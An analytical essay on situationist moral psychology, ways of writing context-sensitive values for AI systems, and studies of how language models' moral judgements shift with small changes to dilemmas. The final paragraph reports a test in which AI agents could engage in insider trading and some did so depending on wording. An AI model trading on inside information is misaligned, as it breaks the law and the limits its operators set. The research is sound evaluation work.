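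Another reply is that virtue is rare, so we should expect most people to fail. Harman and Doris can accept this, but if virtue is rare, it is less useful for explaining how ordinary people behave. Some philosophers add that virtue is a skill acquired by practice. *Moral Psychology* points out that expertise tends to be narrow. For example, people with an exceptional memory for baseball facts don't remember other things unusually well. There is also no agreed way to identify an expert in living well, comparable to the ratings used in chess. If moral skill is equally narrow, years of considerate hosting might do little to prepare someone to notice a stranger in a doorway.

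The most direct objection to the experiments concerns how the subjects understood their situation. Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *Errors about Errors* (2002) that an act is a fair test of a trait only if the person sees the situation as one that calls for that trait. A child who takes coins from an empty classroom may be thinking "finders keepers", in which case the act is weak evidence of whether the child is willing to steal. Critics also object that most of the experiments observed each person only once. By Fleeson's standards, one occasion is almost no evidence of anyone's character, because even very kind people sometimes aren't kind.

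Doris can partly answer the second point. His argument is about how people in general behave, so comparing groups is enough. If nearly everyone had robust compassion, most of the callers who didn't find a dime should have helped. A single occasion could still mislead if it was a poor test of compassion, and failing to pick up some papers is a minor lapse. The objection about understanding is harder for him to answer, because people with robust compassion could fail to help if they weren't paying attention and didn't realise that anyone needed it.

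But the objection has the same weakness as Duncker's argument about money-lending, because people can use it to defend any trait against any evidence unless researchers find out separately how people saw the situation. Researchers could also ask whether noticing is part of the virtue. Few hosts would call a guest considerate if he never noticed that they were exhausted, even if he had the best intentions.

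### Measuring what people notice

The experiments on hurry, the dime and the fine recorded what people did but gave little evidence about what they valued or noticed at the time. The results therefore don't show which people missed or misread the situation and which didn't care. The same uncertainty arises when a guest stays despite the host's yawns.

A better study would ask guests weeks beforehand how much they care about a host's comfort, observe each guest at several dinners, and have some of the hosts yawn at a randomly chosen time. It would also have to find out what the guests noticed. Asking during dinner whether the host seemed tired would prompt guests to look for signs of tiredness, just as the first question about journalists seems to have made people think about fairness. Darley and Batson avoided this problem by waiting until the students had recorded their talks, then asking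 in a questionnaire when they had last seen a person in need, without mentioning the man in the doorway. But by then the students had had time to think about him, and anyone who had knowingly walked past had a motive to remember being too rushed to notice.

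## Ways of writing down values that vary with context

Even if researchers ran that study and learned what guests value and notice, anyone who wanted a machine to advise guests would still have to write the findings in a form the machine could apply to events nobody has studied. AI researchers need such a form because people bring their systems situations that no designer foresaw, and the systems have to respond somehow.

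Many researchers have skipped the question of how to write values down. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values. They also report that 53% treated values as static, but this figure is unreliable because two people reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the question about preferences.

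### Counting situations

If a dinner is described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the host is yawning and whether the guest has promised to help, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and a list of verdicts needs an entry for each. A scoring rule that uses only single features and pairs needs 56 numbers: one for the starting score, 10 for the features and 45 for the pairs. With twenty features, the list needs 1,048,576 entries and the rule needs 211 numbers.

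A rule that assigns numbers to pairs of features lets one feature change the effect of another. If everyone else has gone home, that usually favours leaving, but if the host is also grieving, the number for the pair can make it favour staying. So a holist about reasons could accept such a rule.

However, some features interact in threes. A promise to clear up gives the guest a reason to stay only if she made it, made it freely, and the host still wants the help. A rule that covers only single features and pairs can't give that reason the right strength in all eight combinations of these conditions. One extra number would fix this, but allowing for all 120 possible triples brings the total to 176, and allowing for combinations of every size brings it back to 1,024. Whether anyone can write the rule therefore depends on how many features interact and whether someone can identify them.

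### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Instead of writing a rule, engineers often infer people's preferences from their choices. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model. The probability that someone chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

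Suppose a guest always leaves colleagues' dinners early, always stays late at friends' dinners, and goes to the same number of each. A model that doesn't account for the host will represent her as indifferent because she leaves early half the time, even though she has a firm preference at every dinner. The engineer can add the host as a feature, but must then decide which other features to add.

A second problem is that reversing the sign of both *β* and *U* leaves the predictions unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. The theory that the guest reliably does what she likes least therefore fits her behaviour as well as the theory that she does what she likes best, and more observations of the same kind would not help us choose between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler models can't rule out such implausible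 theories.

### Rules and their exceptions

A single case makes the alternatives easier to compare. It is midnight, the host is yawning, and a guest who promised to help clear up asks an assistant on her phone whether to go home. The host's baby has also just fallen asleep next to the kitchen, which nobody planned for, and washing up would wake it.

One rule might be "If you promised to help, stay until the work is done, unless the host lets you off." The host has only yawned, so under this rule the guest should stay and finish, even though that means waking the baby. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, mention a well-known legal example of the same problem, in which a park bans vehicles to protect pedestrians and then someone in the park needs an ambulance. They also imagine a rescue robot that must never let a human come to harm. If it took this rule literally, it might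 stop a bystander from cutting into a victim's throat to help the victim breathe.

A rule can include an exception for sleeping babies, and Horty's default logic allows exceptions to have their own exceptions. But people usually add exceptions only after something has gone wrong, and a new clause can cause problems elsewhere. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling an AI system to "be safe" after it has done harm, which might make it refuse all medical advice. Still, a host and a guest can both read a rule and know what to expect from each other, which is harder with most of the alternatives.

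### Weights that depend on context

Szabo and Modgil let the importance of different moral theories vary with the context. If *c*(*t*) is the starting weight of theory *t*, its weight in judging action *x* is

*c*ₓ(*t*) = *α* × *g*(*x*, *t*) × *c*(*t*).

Here *g*(*x*, *t*), which is greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how well the theory suits that action in this context, and *α* rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

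The same formula works for values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping promises has a weight of 0.6 and the host's rest 0.4. Staying scores 2 on promises and −2 on rest, while leaving scores 0 on both. The total for staying is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so the guest should stay. If the yawning halves the weight of the promise, the weights become 0.3 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.43 and 0.57. The total for staying is then about −0.3, so she should leave.

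But someone had to decide that yawning halves the weight of a promise, and would have to choose another multiplier for the baby. Szabo and Modgil prove that the right multipliers can turn any starting weights into any others, so the method explains no more than unrestricted redescription does unless someone fixes the multipliers before seeing the verdicts. They don't claim that people do or should adjust weights this way.

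### When the option that every theory prefers loses

Because the weights can differ from one action to another, an option can lose even though it ranks first under every theory. In Szabo and Modgil's example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a store of insulin or an unconscious patient. The country is under blockade, so the insulin might save many lives. Under one theory, the robot always calculates consequences. Under the other, it follows a rule about saving people in immediate danger, and calculates consequences only where the theory has no rule.

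| Theory | Score for saving the insulin | Score for saving the patient | Weight when judging the insulin | Weight when judging the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Rule first, then consequences | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 | | |

Both theories rank the insulin higher. It would also score higher overall, by 2.2 to 1.2, if the robot used the starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for both actions. But the robot has little computing power, so its calculations about consequences are unreliable, and only the rule about the patient is unaffected. After the adjustment for this, the patient ranks higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does.

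Szabo and Modgil think the violation is harmless because it is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. The following invented figures show the usual form of the paradox.

| Hosts who were pleased | Guest left early | Guest stayed late |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed hosts | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Formal hosts | 36 of 90 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
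| All hosts | 45 of 100 (45%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |

Leaving early does better with both kinds of host but worse overall, because most of the guests who left early had formal hosts, who are hard to please. An assistant that learned only from the last row would wrongly reject leaving early. Averaging also hid real effects in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), which tested whether making a language model fairer to some groups made it less fair to others. The combined results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous contexts the model had become significantly less fair on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

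Szabo and Modgil compare the robot's case to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. They say that men were more likely to be admitted overall, although each department admitted women at a higher rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. This comparison seems to count against them, because the overall figure at Berkeley was misleading and the departments' figures were the better guide. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, and they agree on the insulin.

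Another problem is that the doubt about the insulin has no effect on the calculation. Both theories' scores for the insulin are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply both weights by 0.1, but the rescaling then restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. Saving the patient wins only because the theory that scores it 0 has lost most of its weight. It would make more sense to lower the doubtful scores. If the second theory's score for the insulin fell below 3, that theory would rank saving the patient higher, and the two theories would no longer agree.

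### Descriptions of values, ranked by wisdom

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose replacing weights with descriptions of what people look for when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for reconnecting with a close friend wants it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion is a value.

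In their method, a chatbot interviews people about a particular situation and helps each of them describe such a criterion on a "values card". Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which is wiser in that situation. These judgments form a "moral graph", in which each entry contains a context, a value and a value that participants judged wiser.

For a guest who has promised to help an exhausted host, one card might describe keeping one's word, and another might describe attending to what would let the host rest. If participants judged the second card wiser, the assistant could suggest that the guest offer to leave. The second card also applies to the baby without a new clause, because the host won't get much rest if the baby wakes up. But participants didn't know about the baby when they compared the cards, and might have ranked them differently if they had known.

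Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans with three divisive questions, including one about advice on abortion. About 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people's values had won. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highly, although nobody had designated them as experts. But the trial can't show that the winning values were wiser. The researchers also didn't test how a model trained on the graph would behave, which they left for later.

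### Recording why something matters

The moral graph is an example of what Edelman and colleagues call "thick models of value". (All three of the graph's inventors are among the paper's authors, so this is not an independent endorsement.) A thick model gives values a definite structure and can record why people hold them. Like de Font-Reaulx, Edelman and colleagues object that a preference ordering can't represent someone valuing one thing because of another. They don't think plain text is enough either. If a system is instructed to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, it could reasonably conclude that it should give them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

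A model of values can add structure in several ways. It can accept only certain kinds of criteria as values, which would exclude political slogans. It can require each value or norm to connect to something people actually do, or to be useful from many people's points of view. It can also require a new value to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. When honesty conflicts with tact, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

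At the dinner, the model might record that the guest's help matters because it gets the host to bed sooner. This reason doesn't apply if the washing up would wake the baby, so the guest could offer to come back in the morning, an option that the earlier scores left out. But the promise may also matter because the host should be able to rely on the guest's word. If the model recorded only that reason, the guest would have to stay until the host released her from the promise. Somebody has to decide which reasons to record and what to do when they conflict. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

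### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of good assistance. Nobody would then have to write down all of a person's values, let alone humanity's.

Guests and hosts might agree that a phone assistant should remind a guest of her promise to help and leave the decision to her, but shouldn't message the host without permission. They might also agree that a guest who has promised to help should ask the host before leaving. That norm works well in the case of the baby, because the host knows about the baby even if the people who agreed on the norm never thought of one. It works less well if the host is too polite to admit wanting everybody to leave. Norms about who should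 decide also don't help a guest who has listened to the reminder, asked the host, been told to do whatever she likes, and still wants advice.

### Handing hard choices back

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some choices should go back to the person. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) argues that AI designers wrongly assume that if two options are comparable, one must be better or they must be equal. She thinks they can also be "on a par". If staying and leaving were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as ten minutes less washing up, would make it better. If that improvement wouldn't settle the matter, the two weren't equal, yet the guest can still compare them and choose for reasons.

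Chang would have the machine report such a case as a hard choice. If the guest responded by committing herself to being reliable, the machine would give reliability just enough extra weight to make staying better, and keep that weight for later choices. If she stayed without committing herself to anything, it would go on treating similar choices as hard. This fits the view that people settle some of their values only when a question comes up. But Chang believes that a commitment adds new value to an option, so even a perfect prediction of the guest's commitment couldn't replace the commitment itself.

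The machine would have to distinguish a hard choice from a lack of information. Chang argues that they differ, because someone tasting two teas knows how they taste to her and may still find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good. That is plausible for tea, but the guest's difficulty at the dinner is more likely to come from not knowing whether the host still wants help, which she can find out by asking.

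Chang also criticises the common practice of adjusting weights until a few test cases come out right, because the same weights may fail in other cases. She proposes a separate small model for each kind of situation in which the same things matter. Hiring for a factory and hiring for a university, for example, would need different models. She expects the boundaries between kinds of situation to be mostly intuitive. But a dinner with a grieving host is also partly a wake, and choosing the wrong model could mean leaving the host alone.

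### Whether the list of contexts can be complete

All these forms depend on somebody to say which contexts matter, or to recognise them when they arise.

| Form | What stays fixed | Who supplies the contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with exceptions | The wording of the rule | Whoever writes the exceptions |
| Weights that depend on context | The starting weights and the scores | Whoever sets the multipliers |
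| Ranked descriptions of values | The criteria, and their ranking within each context | Whoever chooses the questions for the interviews |
| Recorded reasons | The reasons behind each value | Whoever checks whether a reason still applies |
| Norms for a role | The standards for the role | The people who negotiate the standards |
| Chang's small models | The considerations that matter in each kind of situation | Experts, who decide where one kind ends and another begins |

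A sceptic can object that nobody could finish this work. Chang credits Aristotle with the point that we can't list in advance everything that might bear on an aim in all possible circumstances. Someone who adds sleeping babies to the list may still forget the neighbour who works nights. The rule with 56 numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes somebody has already found the right ten features. Smart and colleagues go further, drawing on anthropology to argue that values take their meaning from particular social and cultural circumstances. If so, even the values on the list might differ from one group to the next.

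The usual reply is that competent people manage without a list. Most guests would see the problem with the baby immediately, though nobody taught them a rule about babies and washing up. Aristotle called this ability practical wisdom. People acquire it from a limited number of examples, so perhaps a machine could too. Jackson, Pettit and Smith similarly argued that children can learn moral words only because there is a pattern to learn.

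This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the task is impossible. A trained model can count as a specification because it gives verdicts in new cases, but people may not be able to read what it learned and may have to check it by testing. Guests also have advantages that a phone may lack. They know what it is like to be woken up, can hear the baby, and can apologise the next day if they get it wrong.

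A specification may not need to cover everything if it has the assistant ask about unfamiliar situations, but the assistant has to recognize them. If it records only ten features and the baby isn't one of them, it can't distinguish tonight from any other night on which the host yawned and a guest had promised to help.

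## How well language models follow small changes in a situation

Designers train a language model on a vast amount of text rather than giving it a list of ten features, and the model may learn from the text which details matter. Researchers can test this by changing one detail of a situation and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

A model can miss a relevant change, for example by telling a guest to stay for dessert after the host has mentioned a migraine. It can also change its answer because of an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the curtains. And when people are divided about whether the guest should stay, it can give the majority's answer as if everyone agreed. A single score for how often a model agrees with people can hide all three failures.

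### Tests from 2023 and 2024

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) built *NORMBANK*, a collection of about 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting and to people's roles, ages or other circumstances. They gave American crowdworkers a setting and a behaviour, and asked when people would expect the behaviour, permit it or find it out of place. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty. Circumstances can also combine in unexpected ways. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda, and usually fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. When other people checked a sample of the entries, a majority judged only about half of them fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in what the checkers knew, such as whether Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year.

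*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,633 short stories, written with GPT-4's help, about etiquette in 75 countries. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner to show how much he enjoyed it. This is a mistake in Egypt, where guests leave a little food as a sign of abundance. Models had to classify the behaviour in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. The best models were right 51 to 55% of the time when given only the country, and about 60% when given only a general value, such as appreciating the host's effort. When given the rule itself, GPT-4 scored 87.6% and the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct 81.8%. Two graduate students who were also given the rule scored 95.6%, but we don't know how well people would do with only the name of the country.

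In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested a classifier that labelled actions in short stories as moral or immoral with 99.8% accuracy. He edited the stories, sometimes by only three to five words, so that the correct label was reversed. Accuracy fell to as low as 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve. But a classifier that ignored every edit would have scored close to zero, because nearly all of its original answers would now be wrong, so this one changed its answer to match the edit about half the time. It also reacted to loaded wording that didn't change the facts, which reduced its accuracy to 77%.

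### Adding one detail to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, later tested 22 much more capable models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with published dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, which the researchers checked by hand. One variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule, such as preventing further crimes by the gang. Another describes the suffering, in this case the hostages' terrified screams. The third makes the hostages your own family. The final set had 302 dilemmas and 585 variations.

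The researchers put every version to each model 60 times, using three forms of the question, both orders of the two actions and ten repetitions. If *p*(*x*) is the share of answers that break the rule in the original dilemma *x*, and *v*(*x*) is a variation of it, the effect of the variation is

shift = *p*(*v*(*x*)) − *p*(*x*).

If a model's answer was to kill the leader in 12 of 60 runs when the hostages were strangers, and in 18 of 60 when they were family, the shift would be 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

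In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Nearly all were more likely to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 points, and strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. People shifted in the same direction, but the details that affected them most were different from those that affected the models most.

| Average shift towards breaking the rule, in points | Benefits spelled out | Suffering described | Family or friends affected |
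|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Models that anyone can download | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Models available only through their developers | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

The figures for people come from 20 dilemmas and those for models from 108, so small differences between the rows mean little. People in the survey were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have made them less responsive to consequences. The models answered without reasoning first, but this probably matters less. When Sauter and Schirmer let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, each of its three shifts changed by less than 1.5 points.

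A model isn't necessarily right to change its answer when details are added. Some philosophers would say that it makes no difference whether the hostages are your family, and the hostages were presumably just as frightened before their screams were mentioned. The cases in which people and models differed are more informative. In dilemmas with an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are at risk, the added details changed people's answers a great deal and models' answers hardly at all. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's answers changed moderately when the benefits were spelled out, but some models went from never banning the user to always doing so.

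Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test irrelevant changes. This is a serious gap because all their variations were meant to push in the same direction. A model that became more lenient whenever a dilemma got longer would seem to respond to consequences and suffering. On average, describing the benefits added 10 words and describing the suffering added more than 12. Changing the hostages to family members added hardly any, so length can't explain that shift. To test whether length explains the other two shifts, the researchers could add a sentence of the same length about the weather and see whether the models' answers still shifted.

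### Whether models move on the same dilemmas as people

A model's judgements could shift as much as people's on average, but on different dilemmas. To check this, Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people, mostly young Europeans, showing each person one version of each of the 20 dilemmas, and correlated people's shifts with each model's. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people most often on the original dilemmas, at 65%, but its shifts had correlations of only 0.28 to 0.50 with theirs. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, yet its shifts in response to suffering had the highest correlation with people's of any model, at 0.61. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can share people's starting judgements without responding to context as they do.

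That is plausible, but the survey was too small to conclude much about particular models. If people were split evenly between the versions, about 33 saw each one. The difference between two versions' percentages would then have a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the biggest average shift in the survey. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 6 of the 66 correlations do. A low correlation may mean that a model responds to changes in different dilemmas than people do, or only that the survey measured people's responses badly.

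### Steering a model's sensitivity

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control sensitivity directly in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers subtracted the activations for each original dilemma from those for its variation. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the variation had made the model more likely to break the rule. The result is a steering vector *s*. When the model read a new dilemma, they replaced its activations *h* with

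*h* + *α* × *s*,

rescaled to the original length. A positive *α* should make the model more sensitive to the added detail, and a negative one less.

On 32 dilemmas set aside for testing, each unit of *α* changed the shift by 2.2 points for benefits, 2.6 for suffering and 1.7 for family. The fitted line for benefits is roughly 8.9 + 2.2*α* points, so the shift disappears when *α* is about −4 and reaches about 20 points when *α* is 5. The line for suffering is 2.4 + 2.6*α*, which crosses zero when *α* is about −0.9 and falls to about −11 points when *α* is −5. At that strength, the steered model is less willing to break the rule after reading about the suffering than the unsteered model is without reading about it. Steering also lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

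The researchers may not have been controlling sensitivity. When they added the vectors to the original dilemmas, without the extra details, the model became more willing to break the rule by 2.0 to 2.8 points per unit of *α*. A control that only changed how much weight the model gave to family ties should have no effect when all the hostages are strangers. The vector may act like a statement that the hostages are family, or it may make the model more willing to break rules in general. One could test this by applying the family vector to dilemmas in which family ties are a reason to keep the rule, such as whether to break a promise to your brother in order to help a stranger. If the model became more likely to break the promise, the vector would have little to do with family.

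### Changes that should make no difference

The most detailed evidence on irrelevant changes comes from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite 2,939 posts from early 2025 without changing the underlying conflict. They then asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

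| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to persuade | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving a verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to a different part of the input | 22.5% |

The models passed the simplest test, since trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking the same question again. Verdicts may reasonably shift somewhat when the point of view changes, because people describing their own quarrels tend to favour themselves. But moving identical instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though the move adds no information about who was at fault. Asking GPT-4.1 the same question again changed only 3.9%.

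The instructions given to the models mattered even more. When the researchers asked for a verdict first, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they supplied the post without any instructions, the figure was 9.2%, and the models mostly offered support and practical advice. The exact gap is uncertain because another model sorted these free answers into categories, and human checkers agreed only moderately about the finer ones. Still, a chatbot may blame someone who describes a quarrel if they ask for a judgement, and sympathise if they don't.

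Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had eight models name the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as unrelated stories and old chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists remained similar in meaning, as measured by software that compares texts. This is compatible with the Reddit results, because a model can name the same considerations both times but weigh them differently.

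Stability is also only part of being sensitive to what matters, since a model that answered "harm, fairness and trust" to every case would be perfectly stable. Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier studies to show that models pick out the right features when there are no distractions. Their comparison of meanings could miss a small but decisive difference, because "the host wants her to stay" and "the host wants her to leave" are similar sentences.

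### When people disagree

In 12 of the 20 dilemmas in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The GPT and Claude 4.5 models were as evenly divided on at most 4. The usual agreement score does not reflect this difference. If 61% of people would kill the gang's leader and a model would do so every time, the model counts as agreeing with people. If people were similarly split on whether a guest should leave a party, a guest who relied on such a model would not learn that about four in ten people would give the opposite advice.

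A model wouldn't help guests much by copying the split in public opinion. If it told six of ten guests in the same situation to leave and the other four to stay, it would match a 60–40 split but give each guest a misleadingly definite answer. A better answer would say that people disagree and explain why, but an experiment that allows only two answers can't show whether a model would give one.

Training may contribute to the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (2024), Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that this process loses information about the situations in which people hold their values. Depending on the situation, people may interpret a value differently,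 need different means to achieve it, or rank it differently against other values.

Leaving out the host causes errors in this method, as it did in the model of a single guest's choices. If 60% of raters imagine a colleague's dinner and prefer "leave now", while 40% imagine a friend's and prefer "stay a while", the standard version of the method scores leaving above staying by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Training then pushes the model towards advising guests to leave, including those at a friend's house, even though none of the raters disagreed about either dinner.

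Arzberger and colleagues recommend recording the situations and values behind people's ratings, giving models richer instructions, and letting systems adapt to their users' situations. Their paper reports no experiment, so it doesn't show how much these changes would help.

### Agreement and reasons

If a test contains few unusual cases, a model can match people's judgements nearly all the time by learning what is usually acceptable, without responding to the reasons behind those judgements. Delphi, a system that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, labelled actions as good or bad with 98.1% accuracy, according to Fitzgerald. But Ziems and colleagues found that it labelled breathing heavily and asking people about their sex lives as inappropriate. Both can be acceptable, the first for an athlete who is running and the second for a doctor during a check-up.

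Scoring cases in pairs makes it easier to detect a model that gives the same answer regardless of the details. For example, the two dinners in a pair might differ in one detail that decides whether the guest should stay or leave. A model that always answers "stay" gets half of the individual dinners right but none of the complete pairs, while one that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the pairs. A model could still get many pairs right by reacting to a single word, such as by answering "leave" whenever the description mentions a yawn, even if the dog yawned rather than the host.

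Asking a model for its reasons doesn't reliably show why its judgment changed. In one Reddit post, a man had tried to nudge his girlfriend to stop drinking tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models answered that nobody was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four now blamed him, and one gave the reason that he should have respected her autonomy. But he treated her the same way in both versions, so that reason can't explain the change.

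A model that never breaks a rule may still not be following the reasons behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents could engage in insider trading. Changing the wording and the names of the agents' tools severely affected four of the models, and results for one of them, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, varied by 71 percentage points. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule in 27,000 trials. They may reject insider trading however it is described, or they may have learned in training to refuse in this scenario, which other researchers had already published. Every version kept the scenario's basic structure, so the results fit both explanations. A more informative version would have the company announce the news publicly before the agent trades. Trading would then be legal, so a model that had refused because of the reasons against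 insider trading should no longer object, while one that had only learned to recognise the scenario would probably still refuse.
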